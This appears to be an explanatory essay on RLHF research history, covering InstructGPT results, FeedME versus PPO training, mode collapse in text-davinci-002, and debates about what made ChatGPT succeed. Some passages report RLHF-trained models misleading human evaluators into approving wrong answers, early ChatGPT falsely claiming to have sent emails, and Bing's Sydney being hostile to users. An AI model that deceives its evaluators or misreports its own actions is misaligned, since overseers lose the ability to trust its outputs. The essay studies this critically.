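Longer training can also bring back the performance losses known as the alignment tax. When the researchers doubled the length of PPO-ptx training for the 1.3B model, its scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's but gradually fell slightly below them.

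### A task with one right answer

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested whether OpenAI's models could remove specific insults from a sentence. Each prompt contained a sentence with up to ten insults and named one to three of them to remove. For example, a model might have to remove only "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot". An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

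| Approximate size | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3B | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7B | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175B | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The 175B GPT-3 succeeded about 15 times as often as the 1.3B instruction-tuned model. The success rate was far higher at 175B than at 6.7B, and tuning made little difference to it at any size.

Scheurer and colleagues call the tuned models InstructGPT, but these weren't necessarily the models that Ouyang and colleagues evaluated. Scheurer and colleagues used them through OpenAI's API and relied on outside estimates of their sizes, which OpenAI didn't publish. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the API versions used the same human feedback data but a "slightly different training method". That method was probably FeedME, which is supervised, so the experiment isn't a direct test of PPO. It does show that a small model tuned on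 human feedback can still fail at a task that a large base model often manages.

The prompts favored GPT-3 somewhat, because they presented the edit as a text to complete. But that can't explain the small model's failure, since the 175B tuned model handled the same prompts.

In another part of the study, one of the researchers compared the two 175B models' summaries of 100 Reddit posts with human-written ones. The researcher preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones 35% of the time, and GPT-3's 19% of the time. The large model's summaries were preferred considerably more often after tuning, but the model was no better at removing a word from a sentence.

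### Was feedback worth 3,900 times the compute?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate a much larger improvement for InstructGPT. They measure it as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* does as well after an improvement as an unimproved model trained with compute *C′*, the gain is *C′/C*.

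OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the compute was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The 175B model took about 130 times as much as the 1.3B model and about 30 times as much as the 6B model. Davidson and colleagues applied these ratios to the InstructGPT paper's chart of win rates:

| Step | What the chart would have to show | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
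| Adding a prefix to GPT-3 | prompted 1.3B beats plain 175B | more than 130 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6B SFT beats prompted 175B | more than 30 |
| RLHF | 1.3B RLHF beats 175B SFT | more than 130 |

Multiplying the last two gives 30 × 130 = 3,900. (A footnote in the same paper instead multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520. It doesn't explain the 4, which may be the rough ratio between the 6B and 1.3B models.)

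The individual factors are fair readings of the chart, but the multiplication goes beyond it. Write *q*(*N*) for the win rate of a model with *N* parameters. The argument needs this chain:

$$q_{\text{RLHF}}(1.3\text{B}) > q_{\text{SFT}}(175\text{B}) > q_{\text{GPT-3}}(5{,}250\text{B})$$

The chart supports the first step. The second assumes that supervised fine-tuning still makes up for a 30-fold difference in size at 175B parameters, so that the SFT model would beat a prompted GPT-3 with more than 5 trillion. OpenAI had no such model to test. The chart directly shows only that the 1.3B InstructGPT beat a GPT-3 about 130 times its size.

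The same arithmetic soon produces absurd results. Including the prefix would make InstructGPT's total gain over plain GPT-3 more than 130 × 30 × 130, or about 500,000. If a base model continues a worksheet when the user wants an answer, making it larger may only improve the worksheet. The base model could then need almost unlimited compute to catch up, even if the smaller model is not especially capable.

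Davidson and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They suspect that combining improvements brings diminishing returns, and they warn that a large gain on a test can simply mean that extra compute doesn't help on that test. They call the preference measure "overly optimistic" because RLHF trains a model to do well on exactly that measure, and they note that most of the language benchmarks showed little or no gain.

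They did find gains of more than 130 on three benchmarks: TruthfulQA and two summarization tests, one on news and one on Reddit posts. This is weak support, because GPT-3's size hardly mattered on any of them. The two summarization tests may also be only one, since the InstructGPT paper gives all twelve models identical scores on both, to three decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. On the eight tests in the earlier table, the gain from InstructGPT's training is below 5 by the same method.

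### When people approve of wrong answers

Judges sometimes prefer the worse answer because they can't tell which one is right. When the researchers asked the 175B InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a fluent paragraph about what "some experts believe", including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. GPT-3's answer, about tasting enlightenment, was no better, but it was obviously not factual.

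Subtler mistakes are a bigger problem. InstructGPT's answer to the question about a list in a short program reads well, and someone who doesn't program would probably prefer it to GPT-3's, but the researchers note that it isn't quite correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured this effect by having people judge whether models' answers were right, before and after RLHF. RLHF raised people's approval of the answers without necessarily making them more accurate. On a question-answering task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. With a more general reward model, it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%.

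Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers, often with complete confidence. They accepted more incorrect computer programs too, though usually with less certainty. The paper attributes this to flaws in the reward used for training, because a model trained on a better reward misled people far less often when it was wrong.

These percentages don't carry over to InstructGPT, which had different tasks and judges. Many of its test prompts asked for stories, advertisements or ideas, which have no correct answer for a labeler to be fooled about. The risk of fooling a labeler is greater for factual questions and code. Model judges can be fooled too. GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA-trained model's math answers to those of a model that was right three times as often.

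### Why the small model could still be more useful

Usefulness depends on more than ability, which is a good argument for the hundredfold reading. Leike gave Kahn the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and getting back more requests of the same kind. That response doesn't help the user, however much information GPT-3 has stored about Apollo 11. A short, simple explanation from the small model would be more useful.

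The benchmarks also poorly represent what customers wanted, which was mostly open-ended writing and ideas. A shop that wants product descriptions, for example, has little reason to care how a model scores on a test of pronouns. Kahn also concluded that academic tests may be a bad guide to what businesses need.

Customers' behavior supports this too. Leike told VentureBeat that customers with access to InstructGPT already preferred it, and that it handled about half of the API's traffic before OpenAI made it the default. Unlike the labelers, customers were choosing a model for their own use, often with money at stake. But the figure covers all sizes of InstructGPT, and customers who used the largest one didn't have to accept a smaller model to get one that followed instructions.

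Generating a token takes compute roughly in proportion to a model's parameters, so the 1.3B InstructGPT needs less than 1% of the compute that a 175B model does. For simple writing in large quantities, the small model could be the sensible choice even if its answers were only about as good as the large one's.

The benchmark scores matter more for harder work, such as translating a contract or answering questions about a long report. The best alternative to the 1.3B InstructGPT was the 175B InstructGPT, which also followed instructions, rather than plain GPT-3. The 175B version outscored the 1.3B version on all eight tests in the table, by 9 points on translation and 26 on choosing the most likely next event.

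## Why was RLHF credited for OpenAI models trained without it?

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT both for the models in its 2022 paper, which were trained with reinforcement learning, and for the models customers used for most of that year, which were not. It explained only the paper models' training in any detail, so many people, including researchers who studied the customer models closely, assumed that both groups were trained the same way.

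### The announcement and its footnote

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced that its InstructGPT models, in beta for more than a year, were now the default on its API. The announcement described RLHF step by step and referred to the models it produced as "the resulting InstructGPT models". Two sentences after reporting that labelers preferred the 1.3B version to GPT-3, it introduced "these InstructGPT models" as the new default.

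In a footnote to that last sentence, OpenAI explained that the deployed models were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data but with a "similar but slightly different training method that we will describe in a forthcoming publication". OpenAI didn't name the method there or mention that it left out reinforcement learning.

Press coverage followed the main text. InfoQ reported in *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 into its new default model. Then, in March, Ouyang and colleagues published their paper, which used the name InstructGPT for models trained with PPO-ptx.

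API customers chose between models with names like text-davinci-001 and, later, text-davinci-002. OpenAI's documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, and the InstructGPT paper said InstructGPT was trained with RLHF, so it was natural to conclude that text-davinci-002 was too. Researchers also used the name InstructGPT loosely, as Scheurer and colleagues did for the API models in their insult-removal test.

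### A model with a favorite random number

On November 8, 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published a post called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", now titled *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Its author, who writes as janus, had noticed that text-davinci-002 often gave almost all its probability to one way of continuing a text, even when many others were reasonable. The post called this "mode collapse".

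The clearest example was a request for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. Rewording the request could change the top choice to 33 or 42, but the top choice usually got between 10% and 70% of the probability. Saying in the prompt that the number came from a fair die didn't even out the probabilities, but making the prompt look like a Python session did.

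A standard measure of how spread out such probabilities are is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p_i* is the probability of answer *i*. If all 101 integers are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. If 97 gets half the probability and the other 100 integers share the rest equally, it falls to 4.3 bits. A model that always answers 97 has an entropy of zero.

Longer answers showed a similar pattern. Asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there was no one answer. When janus changed words partway through the reply, the model usually returned to nearly the same ending. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it became more varied. That suggests fine-tuning had done more than lower the model's effective temperature.

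However, the bugs example was less extreme than it looked. A reader who checked the probabilities found that the model began with "Yes" about 38% of the time and with the evasive opening about 36%. The random numbers are better evidence because the correct distribution is obvious.

### Why reinforcement learning was a natural suspect

By janus's own account, it had become an unquestioned assumption that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The model's narrow outputs then seemed to confirm this, because there is a good theoretical reason to expect RLHF to have that effect.

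Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. If 55% of writers use one synonym and 45% use another, the model does best by giving them probabilities of 55% and 45%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot reward a good mixture of answers.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) works out the consequence for a choice between two outputs. Suppose the supervised model finds answers A and B equally likely, and people prefer A with probability *p*. A perfectly trained reward model scores A higher by ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). Putting that difference into the formula for the best possible model under a KL penalty gives

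$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the 2020 summarizer's β of 0.05, the exponent is 20. A 55% preference for A then becomes odds of about 55 to 1, and the model chooses A more than 98% of the time. DPO has the same optimum as PPO. Actual training may stop well short of that optimum, but it still moves the model toward A.

Someone who believes the RLHF explanation would expect a model to pick one number far more often than others when asked for a random one, but finding this doesn't show that RLHF is the only possible cause.

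### The correction and the model index

Within about two weeks, janus had heard from several credible sources that text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model, and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. In it, janus apologized for helping to spread the mistake and pointed to tweets, a forum post and an article that contained it too. janus had talked with dozens of people over several months about odd behavior "due to RLHF", and nobody had contradicted the premise. The January footnote was the only public statement about the training method that janus had found.

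OpenAI then published a fuller account in its "Model index for researchers". It has since removed the page, but an archived copy survives. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces two of the entries, and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives a similar account of the whole family:

| Model | Started from | Further training |
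|---|---|---|
| davinci | (base GPT-3) | none |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | (base for GPT-3.5) | none |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002, improved | PPO against a reward model |

The index is much more likely to have appeared in late November 2022 than in October, the date given by participants in a later argument. The correction was online by November 23, when another Conjecture post linked to it, and the correction's author didn't yet know of the index. A commenter then announced that OpenAI had "just released" the page and said that it listed text-davinci-003. That model came out on November 28, two days before ChatGPT, so the index can't have been available in October, at least in that form.

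The table also shows a second problem with the original comparison. Because text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, some differences between it and davinci could have come from pretraining. Pretraining probably doesn't explain the number 97, though, since janus found that code-davinci-002's random numbers were much like davinci's.

The index also listed two smaller API models, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001, as FeedME, and OpenAI had fine-tuned the earlier InstructGPT only on demonstrations. Leike reported that customers already preferred InstructGPT before it became the default, but they were apparently choosing supervised models. Their preference is good evidence that human data made GPT-3 more useful, but not that reinforcement learning did.

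### How FeedME uses ratings without reinforcement learning

FeedME is short for "feedback made easy". OpenAI collected outputs from its models, had labelers rate each one's overall quality from 1 to 7, and kept those that scored 7. It then fine-tuned a model to imitate these outputs and human-written demonstrations.

FeedME uses human ratings to select the training texts, then trains the model on them with ordinary next-token prediction. No reward model scores new outputs during training. FeedME therefore uses human feedback but not reinforcement learning, which may be why Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* described text-davinci-003, by contrast, as a "true" RLHF model.

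Filtering outputs can still have some of the same effect as reinforcement learning. Let *q(x,y)* be the probability that a labeler gives answer *y* to prompt *x* a 7. If all the samples come from one model π, the answers that survive the filter have the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\,q(x,y)$$

This has the same form as the best possible RLHF model, with ln *q* as the reward and β equal to 1. If A and B start out equally likely and their chances of getting a 7 are in the ratio 55 to 45, A makes up 55% of the surviving answers. Reaching the 98% in the RLHF example would take 20 rounds of sampling, filtering and perfect imitation. A single round of filtering should therefore narrow a model only slightly.

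The outputs didn't all come from one model, though, and some may have been narrow already. OpenAI described FeedME as distilling the best completions from all its models. When a commenter on the correction asked Leike where the rated samples came from, he said "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models.

If that mix included PPO models, text-davinci-002 could have learned RLHF behavior by imitating them. Filtering might even have increased the share of their outputs. In 2020, 45% of summaries from the 6.7B model trained with feedback earned a 7, compared with 20% from the 6.7B model trained without it. At those rates, if a pool had equal numbers of summaries from each model, 69% of those left after filtering would come from the feedback model. But this is a plausible guess, because neither Leike's answer nor the index specifies how OpenAI had trained the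 models in the mix.

### Does the correction clear RLHF?

The observations of text-davinci-002 still stand, but they are now evidence that supervised fine-tuning can produce mode collapse. They don't rule out that RLHF can too, and the original post also described models that had definitely been trained with reinforcement learning, including OpenAI's over-optimized summarizer. In another case, which Paul Christiano recounted to janus, OpenAI had accidentally over-optimized a model for positive sentiment, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties.

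Around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, Conjecture published a follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The RLHF model, text-davinci-003, lacked its predecessor's strong bias toward 97, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy across four prompts. Even one of the original post's best examples could be produced without fine-tuning. In a story about a lawyer hired to represent Google's LaMDA chatbot, text-davinci-002 had repeatedly made the narrator leave. Given a similar opening at a low temperature, davinci ended the story with someone leaving in six out of ten attempts.

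According to the follow-up, RLHF's KL penalty should keep a model's entropy close to that of the model it started from. This argument is weak when answers are short. If a model starts out equally likely to give any of 101 integers and ends up always giving the same one, the KL divergence grows by only ln 101, or about 4.6. At the β of 0.02 used for InstructGPT, that lowers the reward by 0.09 points, so even a small error in the reward model could outweigh the penalty.

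One commenter strongly disagreed with the follow-up because they had found text-davinci-003 much more collapsed than text-davinci-002 when writing poetry. The older model readily changed subjects and forms, while the newer one kept producing cheerful greeting-card verse. Next-token entropy could miss this, since a model might have dozens of ways to begin each sentence and still end every story with a wedding. The follow-up's author had tried comparing whole completions using OpenAI's embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, but gave up because similar completions came out far apart.

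Neither side could isolate the effect of PPO, because the two models also differed in other ways. The follow-up also inferred from text-davinci-003 that imitating RLHF outputs probably didn't cause the earlier model's collapse. But text-davinci-003 came later and can't have produced those outputs, so imitation could still have caused the collapse.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models, Think and Instruct, before and after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. On average over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. In the Instruct line, the collapse came at the DPO stage. Reinforcement learning then made Think's answers more varied on most tasks, but removed another 37% of the base model's diversity from Instruct's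 answers on grade-school math.

The study links Think's early loss of diversity to supervised training on answers from just two teacher models. FeedME also trained on the outputs of other models, which makes imitation a more credible explanation for text-davinci-002's behavior. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce diversity, depending on the model and the data, so the name of a training method is evidently a poor guide to how varied a model's answers will be.

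### Did OpenAI mislead its readers?

By February 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong had accused OpenAI of lying about its research by letting readers believe for most of 2022 that its deployed models used RLHF. One commenter replied that OpenAI had never explicitly equated text-davinci-002 with the model in the paper. The commenter thought that people who didn't read the documentation very carefully could easily get the wrong idea, and that the company did little to correct them, although individual researchers did.

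The accuser answered that almost everyone had gotten the wrong idea, and challenged others to name anyone who hadn't between the January announcement and the index. Leike's public explanation didn't count, because it came after the index. The accuser was less sure that OpenAI had misled anyone from then on.

The footnote is the best evidence that OpenAI wasn't trying to hide the difference, since it disclosed that the deployed models used a different method. But even a careful reader could learn from it only that the methods differed, not that one of them was supervised. To janus, who already knew that text-davinci-002 wasn't an RLHF model, the footnote suggested that the "mystery method" might not be so different from RLHF.

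"Slightly different" was a poor description of a method that left out reinforcement learning, especially in a footnote to an announcement about reinforcement learning. OpenAI misled its readers and could have prevented the confusion with one more sentence. The public documents don't show that OpenAI meant to mislead them.

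## Did the results show that ChatGPT needed RLHF?

The results did not show that ChatGPT needed RLHF, because neither paper tested a chatbot. OpenAI did train ChatGPT with RLHF, but ChatGPT also differed from GPT-3 in several other ways that could explain its success. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, and it had 100 million users by January, according to estimates reported in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). People who had followed RLHF for years were soon arguing about how much RLHF had contributed to that success.

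### The exchange under Christiano's post

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work at OpenAI, where he had led the team behind the 2020 summarization paper. Critics concerned about AI safety had argued that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied partly that RLHF wasn't yet very important commercially. He wrote that imitation learning "works nearly as well" and that developers could fix many obvious problems by cruder means.

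In a footnote to this claim, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. This guess is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF, since a method can be essential to a product even if it would have arrived only slightly later without one of its inventors. In a more relevant addition to the footnote, he says that RLHF is great, but that people overestimate how differently it makes systems behave compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used.

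Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He thought RLHF deserved most of the credit because it was "approximately the only difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated ChatGPT's effect on AI investment at around $10 billion.

Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, whereas its earlier models were for developers. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT far easier to try, and most people hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues.

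Habryka replied that RLHF lets developers train for a wider range of goals, and that writing enough good demonstrations would have been much more laborious. He also argued that without RLHF it would have been harder to stop the model from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker. He also thought demonstrations give developers finer control than comparisons do, but he conceded that supervised fine-tuning "is worse". Both therefore thought RLHF had an advantage, but they disagreed about how large it was.

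Another commenter suggested that the two methods might differ only modestly in how well they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care most about the bad ones. Someone else replied that this depends on the use, because a person who asks for five answers and picks the best can ignore the worst.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka had a controlled comparison, and both had a stake in the answer. Christiano's research was easier to defend if RLHF had only a small commercial effect, while Habryka had spent two years warning that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI.

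### What OpenAI changed

According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022), human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues, and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on the result.

To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random and sampled several alternatives to it. Trainers ranked these from best to worst. OpenAI then trained the chatbot with PPO and repeated the process several times.

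So ChatGPT had a newer base model than GPT-3, demonstrations, dialogue data, reinforcement learning and a free website. The available comparisons don't separate these well:

| Models compared | Did only one use reinforcement learning? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and ChatGPT | yes | base model, demonstrations, dialogue data, chat website |
| text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | yes | possibly the fine-tuning data and pretraining |
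| text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT | no, both did | dialogue data, chat website |

Habryka's argument relies on the top row, and overlooks the new base model as well as the demonstrations.

For the bottom row, *AlpacaFarm* found only a modest difference between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. ChatGPT won about 61% of comparisons when simulated judges chose and about 53% when crowdworkers did, although the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. The prompts were single instructions, so the test didn't measure how well either model held a conversation, where dialogue data should help most.

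John Schulman, who led ChatGPT's development, has given a plausible reason to think that dialogue helped. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he said that OpenAI's earlier instruction models had to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way", and that labelers found it hard to say what that meant. They had a much clearer idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation. Clearer labels would improve both supervised models and models trained with RLHF.

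OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", and illustrated the claim with a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. It's a striking improvement, but the same announcement says that OpenAI trained both models with the same methods, so the example is better evidence for the new data than for reinforcement learning. (OpenAI had also used the name InstructGPT for supervised models, and it doesn't specify which one gave this answer.)

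### Was text-davinci-003 much better than text-davinci-002?

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closest to a public test of what reinforcement learning added to GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate demonstrations and highly rated outputs (FeedME), and trained text-davinci-003 with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested "real but modest effects", but gave no numbers. Other users' impressions were mixed. One person who had used OpenAI's API most days for about a year saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but was much less sure about text-davinci-003. Another found text-davinci-003 slightly better than text-davinci-002 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. A commenter on Christiano's post had run small Turing tests on dialogues written by text-davinci-002 and was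 unimpressed, but noticed a clear improvement when trying ChatGPT the day it came out. ChatGPT was also trained on dialogue data, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

Even a careful comparison of the two models couldn't isolate PPO's effect. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have learned from better demonstrations. It may also have had extra pretraining. If either helped, PPO contributed less than the difference between the models suggests.

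The comparison could also understate PPO's contribution. If text-davinci-002 imitated outputs from PPO models, it already had part of the benefit. It also learned from human ratings, so it isn't the purely imitative model that Christiano's phrase "good dialogues" suggests. If the two models performed about equally well, that would be evidence that a product didn't need PPO, but not that it didn't need human feedback.

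Controlled experiments are better evidence, though none of them used ChatGPT. Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to its supervised baseline 73.4% of the time, which suggests that "nearly as well" is too strong. But that baseline learned from very short demonstrations. In *AlpacaFarm*, which used demonstrations from a strong model, PPO's advantage over supervised fine-tuning was closer to 61%. With good dialogues from trained writers, ChatGPT's supervised version would probably have been closer to the *AlpacaFarm* case. An advantage of that size is worth having, but it's hard to believe that it made the difference between an obscure product and one with 100 million users.

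### Did RLHF matter most for preventing bad answers?

The InstructGPT results don't support this idea. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced most of InstructGPT's gain in appropriateness for a customer assistant, and InstructGPT was much more likely than the supervised model to write something offensive when told to. But OpenAI's labelers prioritized helpfulness when they ranked outputs for training. RLHF could have had a different effect if they had penalized harmful answers more heavily.

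Habryka thought he had better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot, also known as Sydney, in its Bing search engine. It was often hostile to users, and Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

A commenter replied that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA chatbot didn't do, although their developers hadn't used RLHF either. Sydney could also search the web, and some users tried to plant pages for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame, but was willing to bet that Sydney would still fail much worse than ChatGPT did if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone.

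Schulman's history of GPT-4 weakens the case further. He told Patel that the first fine-tuned versions, in 2022, used everything OpenAI had developed for its instruction-following models, which he called the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort. Those versions were sometimes amazing, but even with that training they made things up and occasionally produced "pretty unhinged outputs".

None of this rules out a large effect on rare failures, because ordinary tests would miss it. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in 10,000. The chance that a test with *n* prompts contains no such answer is

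$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

If a model gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in 10,000, there is about a 73% chance that none will appear in a test on 3,196 prompts, the size of the InstructGPT test set. Yet if 100 million users each sent it one prompt, about 10,000 of them would get a disastrous answer. A second model that failed half as often would be much safer to release, but labelers comparing typical answers would have no way to notice the difference.

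### Schulman's argument about imitation and false statements

In 2023 Schulman argued that imitation can teach a model to state things it doesn't know. If he is right, better demonstrations alone wouldn't have been enough for ChatGPT. OpenAI had already made the core of this argument when it announced ChatGPT. It wrote that supervised training misleads a model because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, rather than what the demonstrator knows.

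Suppose a trainer knows who designed a small-town railway station and writes the architect's name as the demonstration. If the name appeared in the model's pretraining text, fine-tuning teaches the model to report what it has learned. If it didn't, the model can't connect the question to the name, and it learns instead to answer such questions with a confident-sounding name. Conversely, a trainer who writes "I don't know" may be teaching the model to withhold a fact it has learned.

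Reinforcement learning could avoid this, because the score depends on an answer the model itself gave. Say that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Training can teach it to use its own uncertainty this way without anyone first having to find out what it knows.

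This works only if the score reflects the truth. OpenAI acknowledged in the same list of limitations that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". If labelers can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, they will reward both, and the model does best by always answering. OpenAI also found that training ChatGPT to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

The 2022 TruthfulQA test that allowed "I have no comment" as an answer shows how much depends on the cost of an error. Of the supervised model's answers, 21% were both true and informative and 15% were false. For InstructGPT the figures were 32% and 39%. Counting a true and informative answer as 1 point and a false one as −*c*, the supervised model does better if

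$$21 - 15c > 32 - 39c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c > 0.46$$

So the supervised model was the better choice for anyone who thought a false answer did at least half as much harm as a useful answer did good. The automatic grader tended to score PPO models too high, which, if anything, strengthens the case for the supervised model.

Reinforcement learning hadn't solved the problem for text-davinci-003 either. Schulman told Patel that this model was good at writing and poetry, but not as good as ChatGPT at factual accuracy or at knowing its own limits. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber. OpenAI largely fixed this with roughly 30 examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things, and the model generalized to other abilities it lacked. Learning which actions it can't take is simpler than learning which facts it knows, because the right answer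 is always the same, but the fix shows that a model can learn something about its limits from very few examples.

Schulman's argument is convincing against training a model to copy answers that people wrote without reference to the model, but much weaker against supervised training in general. A developer could ask the model each question several times, check the answers, and write "I don't know" only for questions it usually gets wrong. The demonstrations would then depend on which questions the model can answer correctly.

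### Could OpenAI have built ChatGPT without reinforcement learning?

Patel asked Schulman whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought they could have come "decently close" if the service had offered GPT-3.5, but not by fine-tuning once on human-written answers. Even excellent human answers are hard to imitate perfectly, because some may be beyond what the model can produce. Without reinforcement learning, a developer would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's outputs and the model trained on the corrected versions. That could have gotten "pretty close", though it wouldn't have been easy.

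This is the best-informed opinion available, and Schulman, who helped invent PPO, had little reason to play down reinforcement learning. It supports Christiano if "good dialogues" can include corrected outputs from the model, and Habryka if the phrase means conversations that people wrote from scratch. It is consistent with the later finding that models learn more from comparisons of their own outputs. But it is one person's judgment about a model that OpenAI didn't release, and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT gives no results for a supervised version.

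A decisive test would compare three copies of the same GPT-3.5 model, with the same chat format and the same amount of trainers' time for each. The developer would train one copy only on human-written dialogues, another with Schulman's rounds of edited outputs, and the third with ChatGPT's rankings and PPO. The developer would then randomly assign real users to the copies, without telling them which they had, and record how many came back, because return visits are a closer measure of ChatGPT's success than labelers' preferences.

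Researchers would also need to check facts independently, account for length and look for rare failures. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, so a simple preference test could favor the PPO version because its answers were longer. Rare failures would require the most testing. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 20,000, the researchers would need nearly half a million ordinary prompts for each model. They would need fewer if the prompts were written to provoke bad behavior, because both models would fail more often.
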